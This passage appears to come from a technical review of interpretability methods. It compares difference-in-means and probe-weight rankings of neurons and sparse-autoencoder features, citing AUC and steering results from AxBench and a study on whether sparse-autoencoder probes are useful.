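The tie between directions also doesn't show which neuron ranking is better. Two directions can detect a concept equally well while their largest entries belong to different neurons. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, for example, the weights and the mean differences pointed in quite different directions. AxBench measures how well the whole direction performs and doesn't test the neurons with the largest entries. When Wu and colleagues used the directions to change what the model wrote, the difference in means scored 0.239 out of 2 and the probe scored 0.098. Prompting the model scored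 higher than both, at 0.894.

### Features as the units

The dispute about how to score neurons also applies to features, because researchers still have to decide which features go with a concept. Wu and colleagues used labelled passages to calculate each feature's AUC separately and chose the feature with the highest, which is a corpus-based ranking. Choosing features this way raised the average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the poor result for autoencoders came from descriptions that didn't match what the features detect. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reach a similar conclusion about controlling a model's output. When they chose and labelled features with supervision, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

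Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the two families of methods in sequence. They selected the 16 or 128 features with the largest absolute difference in means, then trained a Lasso-penalised logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations, including a Ridge-penalised logistic regression. The 113 yes-or-no tasks, tested mainly on Gemma 2 9B, ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

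For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. They also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where one might expect a small set of meaningful features to help. Including the feature-based probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these settings.

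The feature-based probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" when the test texts were in a different language. The eight features with the largest mean differences included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the feature with the most relevant description raised the AUC on the test texts by 0.024. Choosing features by difference in means can therefore select ones that fit the training data by accident, as can also happen with neurons.

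These results favour classifiers on the full activations over classifiers on a few features, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking features by difference in means. The probes differ in the type of input, the number of inputs and how researchers chose them. A direct test would select equal numbers of features from the same set by mean difference and by classifier weight, then train the same classifier on each selection. It is also unclear whether features are better units than neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which autoencoder features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographical information.
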